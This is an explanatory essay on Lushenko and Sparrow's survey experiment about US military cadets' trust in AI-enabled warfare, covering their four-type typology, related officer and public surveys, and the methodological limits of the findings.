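# Lushenko and Sparrow's survey experiment on US military cadets' trust in AI-enabled warfare

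## What question did the study ask, and what ideas does it rest on?

"Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War" studies how people training to become US military officers view the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in war. Its authors are Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, and Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia and a founding member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The journal *Armed Forces & Society* published it online on 18 October 2024.

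The study tests the common assumption that today's cadets, whom commentators call "digital natives" because they grew up with computers, will trust AI in war more readily than older officers do. Lushenko had earlier relied on a version of this assumption himself in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023). He called that paper's survey of mid-career and senior officers a hard test for AI, because such officers may be more inclined to distrust the technology than their "digital native" juniors.

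In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, an Army War College podcast, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discussed what happens to planning if the assumption is wrong. Sparrow warned that plans may go awry when the people who introduce a weapon don't understand how its users feel about it, and that senior commanders can't extrapolate from their own attitudes to those of younger people. He also objected to the inference that people understand a technology because they grew up with it. Long experience may teach them that the early fears were silly, but it may equally make them less able to notice that the fears were right. Lushenko suggested that cadets may be as much "digital immigrants", people who come to a technology as newcomers, as digital natives.

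### How a survey experiment works

In a survey experiment, the researcher writes several versions of a scenario, randomly assigns them to participants, and compares the answers. An ordinary opinion poll, which asks everyone the same questions, might show that officers who distrust AI also dislike a certain weapon, but not whether one attitude caused the other or whether something else, such as combat experience, caused both.

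The simplest example of the method is Lushenko's October 2023 survey of officers attending the Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, or the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. Four groups read about a military technology that used AI, and the texts differed in the level of decision it served and in whether a human or a machine oversaw it. A fifth group served as a baseline, without those variations. Everyone then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one to five.

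The causal interpretation of the results depends on random assignment. Let Yᵢ(s) be the rating person i would give after reading scenario s. Reading scenario b instead of scenario a changes that person's rating by Yᵢ(b) − Yᵢ(a). Nobody can observe this difference, since each person reads only one scenario. But if chance alone decides who reads b, then enthusiasts, sceptics and combat veterans are equally likely to land in any group, and the average rating among those who read b is an unbiased estimate of what the whole sample would have averaged had everyone read it. The same holds for a. Subtracting the average for a from the average for b therefore estimates the average effect of the change in scenario, subject to sampling error.

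That reasoning applies only to the scenario, because researchers can't randomly assign people's ages. A gap in trust between cadets and colonels might come from age, but also from rank, combat experience or schooling, and Lushenko found that the more educated officers in his own sample trusted AI less. So the experiment can give good evidence on whether machine oversight changes cadets' trust, but the claim about digital natives requires comparing non-randomised groups. Strictly, the estimates also apply only to the people who answered. Lushenko describes his officers as a convenience sample, unrepresentative of the US military as a whole.

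A single change to a scenario can alter several things at once. Moving a technology from the battlefield to the war room changes the level of decision, and probably also how much the reader imagines to be at stake. A conjoint experiment deals with this by varying many features at once and estimating the effect of each. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko describes one that varied nine attributes of a military AI system, covering its use, outcomes and oversight.

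### Trust and support

Lushenko's 2023 article defines trust as the belief that an autonomous technology will dependably do what its users expect of it, in the service of goals they share. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) instead defines it as the decision to use a technology because one perceives that it will perform reliably. Both definitions amount to a willingness to use a technology because one expects it to work. Lushenko distinguishes trust from legitimacy, the sense that a use of force is rightful. An attitude survey can't establish whether a system deserves trust.

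Support means approval of the military's adopting or using a technology. A person can support a technology without trusting it, or the reverse. For example, a major might expect new targeting software to confuse farm trucks with missile launchers, and prefer not to rely on it, but still back its purchase because a rival is about to field something similar. Her colleague might be certain that an AI commander would make fewer mistakes than any general, but still oppose one because he believes no machine should send people to their deaths.

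The major supports AI without trusting it, which is the more familiar position in this research. Lushenko borrows the name "trust paradox" for it. On the podcast he attributed it to military culture, in which senior leaders describe AI as game-changing and necessary for keeping an edge over adversaries, and officers learn to support what they don't trust. A survey with a single question about "attitudes to AI" would miss this difference between support and trust.

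A weakness of defining trust as a decision to use something is that a rating from one to five is only a proxy for that decision. Lushenko concedes that users' trust may amount to over-reliance, and that it may be partly performative, since leaders set norms and subordinates notice what their leaders want to hear. Cadets, at the bottom of the hierarchy, seem at least as exposed to that pressure as colonels.

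### Four types of AI-enabled warfare

Lushenko had previously researched drones, and he complained that people in that field used "drone warfare" to mean a type of aircraft, a counterterrorism policy or remote fighting in general. Nobody can test attitudes to something so loosely defined, so he and Sparrow divided military AI into attributes that an experimenter can vary one at a time.

One attribute is the level of decision. Tactical decisions concern the fighting itself, such as which target to hit and how quickly. Strategic decisions concern the war as a whole, and match its aims with ways of fighting and with the people, equipment and supplies available. Campaign planning falls between the two and has no category of its own in the typology. The other attribute is whether the overseer is a human or a machine. Combining the two attributes gives four types.

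| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Tactical decisions** | Centaur warfare | Minotaur warfare |
| **Strategic decisions** | Mosaic warfare | Singleton warfare, or the "AI-general" |

The term *centaur warfare* describes most of today's AI-enhanced weapons. The MQ-9 Reaper drone, for example, can fly on autopilot and adjust its height and speed to terrain and weather, but people make the targeting decisions.

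*Minotaur warfare* is the reverse, with machines directing human fighters. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, give the example of artillery that people haul into place and load, while software chooses the targets and may even aim and fire the guns. In Monash University's *Cyborg soldiers of the future*, Sparrow says Ukraine's forces already assign targets to weapons with an algorithm like the one Uber uses to match drivers with riders.

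In *mosaic warfare*, people remain in charge of strategy, with help from algorithms. Staff planning for a long war in the Indo-Pacific might use software to forecast the enemy's next moves, compare possible strategies and organise supply across an ocean. Such software is a decision-support system, which makes recommendations that a person may accept or reject. Lushenko cites the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, a US Defense Department system for real-time threat forecasting, as one component.

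In *singleton warfare*, AI would also control strategy. An AI system might decide which front receives the reserves and when to escalate, and human commanders would carry out its plan. In 2023, Sparrow and Henschke judged that an AI general was not yet feasible, so survey respondents who read about one have to imagine it.

The categories in the grid are less clear-cut than they look. Lushenko explains machine oversight partly through "killer robots", weapons that operate with little or no human supervision, and partly through machines that control human troops. These are different arrangements, because a pilotless aircraft that hunts for targets on its own does not command any troops. One respondent might give a low rating out of dislike for autonomous killing and another out of dislike for taking orders from software, and the ratings would not show the difference. The distinction between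 minotaur and singleton warfare is also newer than the idea of minotaur warfare. Sparrow and Henschke had presented a force under an AI general as the *ultimate* minotaur, but the typology gives it a category of its own.

### From the centaur to the minotaur

The centaur metaphor comes from Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security who earlier led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. He proposed it as an alternative to choosing between human soldiers and autonomous machines. He argued that because computers react fast and handle large amounts of data, while people cope better with surprises and moral dilemmas, a team with a human head and a mechanical body should beat either alone. Scharre and Sparrow (2023) debated the metaphor in *AI*, another Army War College podcast, where Scharre traced it to chess. After losing to IBM's Deep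 Blue in the 1990s, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of the game in which humans and computers play as teams, and for a time those teams were the strongest players in the world. They no longer are, and Scharre grants that the human now adds nothing in chess and "just gets in the way". This is a problem for the metaphor, though war is much messier than chess.

Sparrow and Adam Henschke, a philosopher at the University of Twente, published their reply in *Parameters*, the Army War College's quarterly, in spring 2023. Their argument starts with the founders of AI research, who expected calculation and chess to be the hard part. Machines turned out to handle those fairly well but to struggle with things small children do without thinking, such as crossing a cluttered room or picking up a cup. AI was also advancing faster than robotics. So when people and machines work together, it is often easier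 to automate the mental work than the physical work.

Civilian work already looked this way. In Amazon's warehouses, algorithms determine where goods go, and workers fetch items by following instructions on handheld devices. The storage follows no fixed layout, so workers couldn't find the products without the system. Truck drivers follow routes set by logistics software, while sensors monitor their driving. Sparrow and Henschke think military planners overlooked this pattern because the best-known unmanned systems fly, and the air contains few obstacles and nothing to pick up. Land and sea operations need someone to cross mud and snow, clear buildings, emplace guns, load weapons and service engines. Tracking and prioritising targets are much easier to hand over to machines than this physical work.

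This alone would give machines an advisory role. Sparrow and Henschke argue that advice would turn into command partly through automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. A soldier whose headset marks a figure as a threat is unlikely to disagree, especially when the software draws on sensors that the soldier can't see. Once the system has a good record, overruling it puts comrades at risk, so its advice effectively becomes an order. Competition also pushes militaries to give machines command, since a force that waits for human decisions may lose to one that doesn't.

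Sparrow and Henschke use the same reasoning to reclassify existing weapons. Scharre's model centaur is an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds with a computer-controlled Gatling gun, and a human operator must authorise each engagement. They suggest that the weapon is really a minotaur if the operator almost never refuses. This is a good point, but it creates a problem for the typology, because the difference between human and machine oversight then depends on how people behave and can't be determined from the design alone.

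Their article warns about minotaurs but also makes a moral case for them, since minotaurs might prevent friendly fire and keep soldiers alive. They worry, however, that a machine with power over soldiers' lives treats them as mere tools, and that it is unclear whom grieving parents should blame. They also admit that the contrast with centaurs is overdrawn and depends on where one draws the boundary of the team, since a squad that takes orders from software may itself answer to a human officer.

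Scharre accepts most of the technical argument, but he objects that a machine's performance doesn't determine whether it is put in charge, because people choose how to use a technology. China and the United States, for example, use facial recognition very differently. Armed forces have also been slow and wary in adopting AI. Scharre put it at about 1 percent of the US defence budget in 2023, despite what officials said about its priority. He found military professionals to be among the most conservative people on the subject, since decisions about force are the core of their profession. He expects them to value a machine's speed and precision, but to hesitate over one that makes strange moves whose purpose becomes clear only much later. If he is right, minotaurs have better prospects at the tactical level than AI generals have at the strategic level.

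Sparrow answered that soldiers will quickly adopt whatever keeps them alive, and that reliance on AI can spread through an institution by daily habit even where the rules forbid it. That seems a good reply to the claim that armies will choose deliberately, though it doesn't make machine command inevitable. Evidence from Ukraine is mixed. Kirichenko (2025) reports that AI has raised the accuracy of strikes by small piloted drones from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent, and that people remain crucial for logistics, which fits the minotaur model, and for final judgment, which fits the centaur. Drones also cause 70–80 percent of casualties in that war. Flying machines therefore already do much of the killing in a land war, which weakens the assumption that ground combat must wait for better robots.

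Scharre's objection gives some weight to the attitudes of future officers, since they will be among the people who choose. Sparrow urged planners to listen to people lower in the hierarchy and asked why anyone would enlist to be "fodder for the machines".

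## How was the cadet experiment done, and what did it find?

Lushenko and Sparrow surveyed US military cadets about AI in war, using their typology of centaur, minotaur, mosaic and singleton warfare. This account draws on the second part of their May 2024 podcast, the published summary of the first part, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 1)* by Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke (2024), and later papers by Lushenko and others. None of these sources gives the number of cadets, their schools, the survey's date, the wording of the scenarios or the size of any effect.

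### The cadets and the survey

In the United States, "cadet" can mean a student at a military academy such as West Point or a civilian university student training through the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC). It is unclear which group answered Lushenko and Sparrow's survey. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) come closest to an answer in *What is Human in Judgment*, where they infer from the survey that West Point cadets will be optimistic about AI but discerning about its use. However, they don't say that the respondents attended West Point. Their own separate experiment, with 236 West Point cadets, took place in May 2025, after Lushenko and Sparrow's article had appeared.

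Where the cadets studied affects what their answers mean. According to Kahn and colleagues, West Point teaches all its cadets the basics of working with AI, and even English majors become familiar with military technology. This description is based on academy material from 2025, so it may not exactly fit earlier classes. If Lushenko and Sparrow surveyed academy students, any caution they found might partly reflect this teaching. ROTC students take ordinary degrees alongside their military courses, so the same answers from them would be better evidence of the views of educated young people who want to become officers.

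In his 2026 article on senior officers, Lushenko cites the cadet study when he calls for more research on how the level of decision and the type of oversight affect trust, so those two attributes were probably central to the cadet study's design. His 2023 survey of senior officers is not a reliable guide to the rest of the design, because nothing shows that the cadets read the same scenarios.

The main outcome was trust. Lushenko groups the study with research that measures trust in AI rather than "meaningful human control", which is harder to measure. That term refers to a contested standard for how far people must understand, direct and be able to stop a weapon system. His remarks on the podcast indicate that the study also covered support. He and Sparrow also looked for what he calls "microfoundations", the values and beliefs that underlie an overall attitude. He noted that people may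 not be conscious of these until someone asks them to explain themselves.

### The findings

Lushenko reports that servicemembers distinguish between AI used on the battlefield and AI used in the war room. He cites both the cadet study and a work by Toni Erskine and Steven Miller for this, and he writes about servicemembers in general, so this is only loose evidence about cadets. He relates this to the distinction some experts draw between "autonomy in motion", meaning machines that move through the physical world, and "autonomy at rest", meaning software that works on information. The two distinctions don't match exactly, because a minotaur system is used on the battlefield but may consist entirely of software that tells people where to go.

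Lushenko said on the podcast that training could raise the cadets' trust in minotaur warfare to about the level of their existing trust in AI for strategic decisions, which suggests that they trusted minotaur warfare less. One possible reason is that a new lieutenant can easily imagine taking orders from a minotaur system, whereas strategic software would mostly advise generals.

Even so, the gap in trust may have little to do with the level of decision. "AI for strategic decisions" could mean mosaic warfare, which a human oversees, or singleton warfare, which a machine oversees. Minotaur warfare is tactical and overseen by a machine, so it differs from singleton warfare only in the level of decision, but from mosaic warfare in both level and oversight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cadets' average trust was 2.5 out of 5 for both minotaur and singleton warfare and 3.2 for mosaic warfare.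 The whole gap of 0.7 between minotaur and mosaic warfare would then come from human oversight, even though it could look like an effect of the level of decision.

There is some evidence that oversight mattered to the cadets. Lushenko found that senior officers wanted some help from AI but did not endorse handing decisions wholly to machines, and he writes that this corroborates the cadet study. But cadets who reject full delegation could still disagree widely about how to use AI. One might let software choose every target as long as an officer approves the list, while another might use it only to check work done by hand.

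Cadets also cared whether the use of AI complies with domestic and international law. Lushenko describes this as a consideration in their trust, which is a little odd given his definition of trust, since a weapon can perform reliably while its use breaks the law. Perhaps the cadets saw lawful conduct as part of a military system's reliability. They may also have used the trust question to express approval. If the scenarios randomly varied whether the use of AI was legal, the result is evidence that legality changes trust. If cadets mentioned the law when explaining their answers, the result only shows what reason they gave, and people training to be officers know they are supposed to care about the law.

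Kahn and colleagues summarise the attitude as trust in AI in theory, combined with a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI", meaning caution about what AI should do and who should supervise it. They attribute this to both the cadet study and Lushenko's article on senior officers, so it does not describe cadets alone. The summary fits the other findings and counts against the idea that young people who grew up with computers will trust military AI across the board, but it doesn't show that cadets are as wary as senior officers.

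### Can cadets learn to trust machine command?

Lushenko made a stronger claim on a podcast he made with colleagues, saying the research found that cadets "can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare". A survey taken at one time can't show that training changes cadets' attitudes.

A single survey of untrained cadets measures only their trust before training, so it can't show whether training with a system that directs soldiers would change it. A proper test would measure cadets' trust, randomly choose some of them to train with such a system, and then measure everyone again. The estimated effect of training is the change in average trust among the trained cadets minus the change among the others. This subtraction removes the influence of anything else that happened to both groups in the meantime, such as news of a battlefield accident.

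Lushenko did not describe any training that the cadets received. Some scenarios may have mentioned that soldiers had trained with the system, in which case higher ratings would show the effect of reading about training. Or cadets with more technical schooling may have trusted AI more, but people who already like AI are more likely to choose technical courses. He may also have meant that attitudes are still open to influence early in a career, which is plausible but is conjecture rather than a result. He made the remark in conversation, five months before the article appeared, so it deserves less weight than a published estimate.

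Researchers can follow cadets for longer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers, 62 cadets on a military strategy course worked for three months with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence, validate targets and analyse threats. Researchers randomly assigned 21 cadets to a human adviser and 41 to a robot. Both kinds of adviser gave the same functional support, so the design can isolate the effect of having a robot instead of a human. A test of Lushenko's claim would also need cadets who did no such training, and preferably more people. With groups this small, the averages must differ by about half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

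Ratings alone would not show whether training works either. Training might only teach cadets to support what they don't trust, as Lushenko thinks senior officers have learned to do, or to report trust they wouldn't act on. A more informative test would give them a mixture of good and bad machine orders and record which ones they follow. Training succeeds if cadets follow more of the good orders without following more of the bad ones.

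By that standard, good training might even lower trust. Sparrow pointed out that the airline industry, which has handled automation well, teaches people to consider that their instruments may be wrong and to keep up the skills they need to check them. Lushenko described an exercise at the Army War College in which one group of students planned without AI, another used it to look for things they had missed, and a third used it from the start. The class concluded that people need experience and expertise to recognise bad output. Trust may also fall without teaching. Lushenko cites research in which users' high initial trust in AI declined as the systems underperformed and made errors, so a rise in trust straight after a course might not last through a year of use.

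It also doesn't follow that militaries should train cadets to accept machine command. A year after the podcast, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) recommended banning AI systems from issuing battlefield commands to human soldiers, in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. They argue that such systems make confident errors and that people tend to trust them too much, especially when the systems seem fluent and authoritative. In command, they argue, this could suppress dissent and blur accountability. The recommendation is compatible with what Lushenko said on the podcast, because if soldiers easily learn to trust machine orders, the case for a ban is stronger, unless the machines deserve that trust. The paper uses "minotaur warfare" and "AI generals" for the same thing, however, whereas the typology behind the cadet study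 separates tactical from strategic command.

### Familiarity and understanding

Lushenko's suggestion that cadets may be digital immigrants as much as natives follows from his claim about training. If growing up with computers were enough to make people trust military AI, they would not need training to trust it. He thinks younger people are more fluent with gaming and social media, but that fluency doesn't give them experience with systems that select targets or direct a platoon. Cadets are as new to those systems as everyone else. Even conversational AI arrived near the end of their schooling, since a cadet who was 20 in 2024 was about 18 when ChatGPT appeared.

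Knowing that someone grew up with a technology doesn't show whether they will trust it. People usually assume that digital natives trust technology readily because they are familiar with it. Kahn and colleagues call West Point cadets "AI natives", but think greater experience and knowledge may make cadets less likely to rely on AI too much. Lushenko also cites research suggesting that people born between 1997 and 2007 are sceptical of AI.

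On the podcast by Lushenko and colleagues, Sparrow considered what to conclude if young people do become more comfortable with AI. Familiarity may bring wisdom, as when people stop worrying about what the internet is doing to their brains. Or it may bring what he calls corruption, in which digital natives give up, without noticing, something valuable that earlier generations had. He challenged the inference that we should defer to young people because they are used to a technology, but left open which account is true of AI.

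The cadet survey can't distinguish informed trust from complacency, since both predict the same answers. If cadets who use AI every day rated a targeting system 4 out of 5 and those who rarely use it chose 2, the frequent users might have learned that the system works, or they might have stopped looking for its faults. The low ratings could likewise come from cadets who know the system's weaknesses or from cadets who find it strange.

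Sparrow's accounts describe how people change as a technology spreads, but a survey taken once compares people who already differ. If cadets and colonels gave different answers, the difference might come from when they grew up, or it might disappear as the cadets aged and gained command. To begin separating these explanations, researchers would have to survey the same cadets again as captains and majors, and compare them with later classes of cadets.

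A further experiment could test part of Sparrow's question more directly by giving experienced and inexperienced users a system with known faults and counting how many each group catches. If the experienced users caught more, that would support the view that familiarity brings understanding. But the test would not measure everything Sparrow fears losing. A soldier might become very good at spotting a machine's mistakes and yet no longer be troubled that a machine gives the orders. Whether that would be a loss is a moral question that neither the test nor the survey can settle.

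## Do senior officers and other groups answer differently?

Cadets seem to trust military AI more than senior officers do. In October 2023, Lushenko ran a conjoint experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. A month later he extended it to ROTC cadets across the United States, nearly 500 of whom completed it. In his Modern War Institute article on the two surveys, he reports that the cadets trusted AI as a partner more than the officers did, but he doesn't give the size of the gap.

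This may be the survey behind Lushenko and Sparrow's 2024 article, since the timing and subject fit. But Lushenko doesn't mention Sparrow or say that the scenarios varied the level of decision, so 500 may not be that study's sample size. It is also unclear whether youth explains the gap.

### Oversight and trust among senior officers

Lushenko ran his experiment on the four types of warfare at the same two colleges in the same month. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) published his account of it at the end of November.

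The officers trusted singleton warfare least. Lushenko reports that average trust was 18.8 percent below the baseline for singleton warfare and 10.5 percent below it for mosaic warfare. Because the two types differ only in oversight, these figures imply that replacing human with machine oversight lowers trust by 8.3 percent of the baseline group's average rating. If that rating were 3 on the five-point scale, an invented figure, the drop would be about a quarter of a point.

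More than half of the fall for singleton warfare also appears when a human is in charge, so machine oversight doesn't explain that part. These officers were wary of strategic AI itself, at least compared with whatever the baseline group imagined.

The estimate of 8.3 percent is also less certain than it looks. Lushenko tested each type against the baseline but doesn't report a test of singleton against mosaic warfare. If each group had 50 officers and their ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 0.4 points, larger than the quarter-point drop. Bringing the margin below a quarter point would take more than 120 officers per group.

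Support for singleton warfare was 18.3 percent below the baseline, almost the same fall as for trust. For minotaur warfare, Lushenko gives a change in support of "around 6.5 percent" without saying whether support rose or fell. He writes that, relative to the baseline, officers supported minotaur warfare more than the other types, which could mean that support rose or that it fell the least. A rise seems likelier, because he adds that support for minotaur warfare shifted more than trust in it did and offers this as evidence that support exceeds trust, which would be an odd argument if support had dropped.

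On either reading, officers supported minotaur warfare more than centaur warfare, even though a human oversees the machine in centaur warfare. This is hard to reconcile with Lushenko's conclusion that officers consistently prefer human control. Their support seems to depend on what the machine controls, since they were fairly willing to back one that runs a battle but not one that runs a war.

### The trust paradox

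Officers also supported minotaur warfare significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this the "trust paradox", a term from *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"* (2023), which he wrote with Kreps, George and colleagues. They compare it to the way people keep using social media despite worrying about privacy and misinformation.

Kreps and colleagues surveyed 1,008 US citizens in October 2022 about AI in armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation. Some people supported AI they didn't trust, and this paradox was especially marked for police surveillance. The beliefs that helped to explain it were that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, that it saves effort, that later versions will be more trustworthy, and that those who don't use it will miss out.

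Beliefs like these may resolve the paradox, because an officer who thinks a targeting system is unreliable today can sensibly support buying it if she expects engineers to fix it before the next war. Lushenko suggests that officers back minotaur warfare because they expect it to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it. He adds that they may also feel obliged to embrace it, since new Army and Navy plans for fighting rely on it. Either explanation would produce the same ratings, so the survey results don't show which one is correct.

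Average ratings don't show how many officers hold the paradoxical view either. Suppose ten officers all rate their trust at a neutral 3, while five rate their support at 4 and five at 3. Average support is then 3.5 and average trust is 3.0, yet none of them distrusts the technology. The share of officers who rate their support at 4 or 5 and their trust at 1 or 2 would be more informative.

Lushenko extrapolates from this finding to ask whether officers might support handing tactical nuclear decisions to AI that they don't trust. He grants that the idea may seem outlandish and wisely calls for far more testing. None of the scenarios he describes involved nuclear weapons, and support for a machine that directs a platoon is poor evidence of support for one that can launch a warhead.

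### What makes officers trust a system

The conjoint experiment gives a more detailed picture. Nearly 100 officers each rated nine imaginary technologies, which produced more than 800 ratings. The technologies varied in nine features:

- whether they operated on the ground, in the air or in space
- their purpose
- their precision
- their autonomy
- the number of civilians killed
- the number of friendly soldiers saved
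- their contribution to the mission
- who regulated them
- which other country used them

Software picked the level of every feature at random, so the difference in average rating between fully autonomous technologies and those under partial human control estimates the effect of autonomy alone. Statisticians call this effect an average marginal component effect. It is the change in average rating when one feature moves from one level to another and the others stay the same, averaged over all possible combinations of the other features.

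Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting one and dividing by four. Multiplying an effect by four turns it back into points on the original scale.

| Feature | Compared with | Effect on the 0–1 scale | Points on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Control shared between human and machine | −.09 | −0.36 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +.11 | +0.44 |
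| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0–2 deaths | −.31 | −1.24 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +.09 | +0.36 |

Lushenko describes such effects as changes in the probability of trust, but the officers gave ratings, not yes-or-no answers. The figure for full autonomy means that the average rating was about a third of a point lower, not that nine more officers in every hundred distrusted the system.

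Officers' average trust stayed above the midpoint of the scale even for fully autonomous systems, which scored .59, or about 3.4 out of 5. Systems under shared control scored .68, or about 3.7. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those under shared control, so they didn't simply want as much human control as possible. They had less trust in autonomous systems that carried out strikes, where the estimated effect was −.12.

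Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, lowering average trust to .47, below the midpoint. One officer distrusted any system that might kill one or two thousand civilians to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many Americans. The size of an effect depends on how far apart the levels are, so the results don't show that officers care three times as much about civilians as about human control. Going from almost no deaths to the highest number in the survey is a drastic change, and the effect would probably have been smaller if the survey had stopped at 20 deaths.

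The officers' average trust was .67 under international regulation and .66 under US regulation, a difference that could easily be chance. They wanted the technology regulated, but there is little sign that they cared who regulated it. Lushenko nevertheless puts special weight on international regulation, and one officer told him that international oversight was needed to ensure respect for international law.

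Which other country used the technology also made no clear difference. But in the four-group experiment, officers who thought that adoption abroad forced the United States to follow tended to trust AI more. Lushenko did not randomly assign that belief, so it may be more common among people who already like AI. The conjoint experiment still doesn't rule out an effect of competition, because every technology in it had a foreign user, either a rival such as China or an ally such as France. It included no case in which only the United States had the technology.

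### Were the officers judging strategy?

Lushenko's 2026 article presents the conjoint results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but the scenario hardly mentions strategy. It describes a large war "in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled military technology" against an adversary of similar strength. The features that follow, such as strikes, precision and soldiers saved, suggest a weapon or a surveillance system. Officers were not asked to imagine software that advises a president on whether to escalate. In the Modern War Institute article two years earlier, Lushenko had described the same experiment as a study of trust in AI "on the battlefield".

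He defends the strategic reading by arguing that ground forces are decisive in large wars, so how they use AI has strategic consequences. He also argues that senior officers probably judge AI by similar standards at every level, because they have to connect tactics to strategy. But almost anything an army does in a large war has strategic consequences, and that doesn't make a drone strike a strategic decision. The claim about similar standards is hard to reconcile with his four-group experiment, in which officers backed machine oversight of tactics and rejected it for strategy. He concedes that researchers who doubt the claim could repeat the survey with scenarios specifically about strategy, such as how to deter an enemy or end a war. Until someone does, the results are best read as evidence about AI-enabled military technology in general.

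Lushenko also suggests that the findings may hold in other countries, because senior British officers weigh similar factors when they judge AI for tactical and strategic decisions. The study he cites, *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025), is about human augmentation rather than attitudes to AI. Human augmentation is the use of science or technology to raise people's performance above normal human limits. Miron and colleagues held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving military personnel about nine ethical principles, including informed consent, privacy and international law. Some of these principles would matter for AI too, but the study offers no evidence on whether British officers would trust an AI general.

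### Australian cadets, Finnish officers and the public

In early 2019, researchers surveyed more than 800 cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy, almost all aged 18 to 24. Galliott and Wyatt report in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* how willing they were to deploy alongside robots at four levels of independence. When a person controlled every function, 3.3 percent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. When the robot could make pre-programmed decisions about using force within a set area, 51.7 percent were still willing or somewhat willing.

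Galliott and Wyatt write that a majority would not deploy with fully autonomous robots, but their figures suggest the unwilling share was slightly under half. It was 41.9 percent in the navy, 48.2 percent in the army and 50 percent in the air force, or about 47 percent when the services are weighted by size. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT by more than three years, and it measured willingness to deploy rather than trust. But it shows that young people in uniform were uneasy about autonomous weapons before most of them had used a chatbot.

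Finnish officers hold similar views. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys of students on the General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. The students strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks, as long as humans stayed involved in the decisions.

Civilians set similar limits on military AI. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, not at all appropriate, to 7, completely appropriate. A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was rated lowest in every country, even though the question described it as a defence system. Most other uses were acceptable to the average respondent. Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint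 of their scale as 3.5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. The autonomous system's average rating was below 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89.

People who thought AI would benefit society were much more likely to support its military use. People who thought AI was risky were also more likely to support it, though this link was weaker. Jungherr and colleagues had predicted that this group would be less supportive. They suggest that people who see AI as powerful and dangerous may also think their country can't do without it. That would resemble the trust paradox, although the survey asked about support rather than trust.

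### Why the gap is not proof of a generational difference

Young and old respondents alike rate full autonomy poorly in these surveys, so the greater trust that cadets showed in Lushenko's extended survey probably does not mean they would accept any machine. He also found that cadets were more willing than officers to work with less accurate systems, which pick the wrong target more often, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

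He says that misplaced optimism does not explain the cadets' trust. Perhaps they understood that the system would make errors and thought victory was worth them. If so, their ratings were closer to support than to trust, since they approved of a system they expected to make mistakes. But they may also have had a weaker sense of what hitting the wrong target means, because they had never had to answer for it.

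The finding about accuracy is more reliable than the finding about overall trust, because some groups may give higher ratings than others whatever the question. If cadets rate everything 0.3 of a point higher, this inflates their average trust but doesn't change the difference between their ratings of precise and imprecise systems. Comparing ratings across the randomised features therefore gives reasonable evidence that accuracy mattered less to these cadets than to these officers.

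These results can't show that cadets and officers differ because of their generation. Most of the officers were between 36 and 55, and rank, schooling and combat experience tend to come with age. Suppose, using invented numbers, that average trust was 3.6 among cadets and 3.2 among officers. If eight in ten officers had seen combat, no cadets had, and combat lowers trust by half a point, then combat would account for the whole gap of 0.4, with no effect from growing up with computers. Rank or schooling could explain the gap just as well.

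Researchers often deal with such problems by comparing people who differ in age but are otherwise alike. Almost no such comparisons are possible here, because the army has no 20-year-old colonels and few cadets have served for two decades. A statistical model can still estimate the effect of age, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how such people would answer.

The groups are also hard to compare because different kinds of people ended up in each sample. War-college students are officers who stayed in the military for many years and were then selected for advancement, whereas many of the cadets will leave after a few years. If enthusiasm for new technology makes people more likely to leave for civilian jobs, senior officers would be warier than cadets in every generation. Both groups were also convenience samples. Cadets who like AI may have been more willing than others to take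 a survey about it, and nobody knows whether the same was true of the senior officers.

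## What do the findings mean for human control of military AI?

Lushenko and Sparrow's survey measured cadets' attitudes toward AI-enabled warfare but did not measure how they would use AI systems. Human control depends on that behaviour, and stated trust may not predict it. An officer who rates his trust in targeting software 4 out of 5 might still catch its mistakes, while a colleague who rates his at 2 might approve whatever it recommends because he is tired.

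Kahn and colleagues measured both attitudes and behaviour in their West Point experiment. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust in AI was 0.61 among the cadets and 0.59 among similar members of the public. But the cadets followed wrong advice from an algorithm less than half as often as the public did, and people's trust scores did not help to predict whether they would follow it.

### Two ways to misuse advice

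Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's advice. People show it when they act on a wrong recommendation or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it.

Aversion to automation can also kill people, though automation bias gets more attention, partly because AI errors tend to look plausible. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

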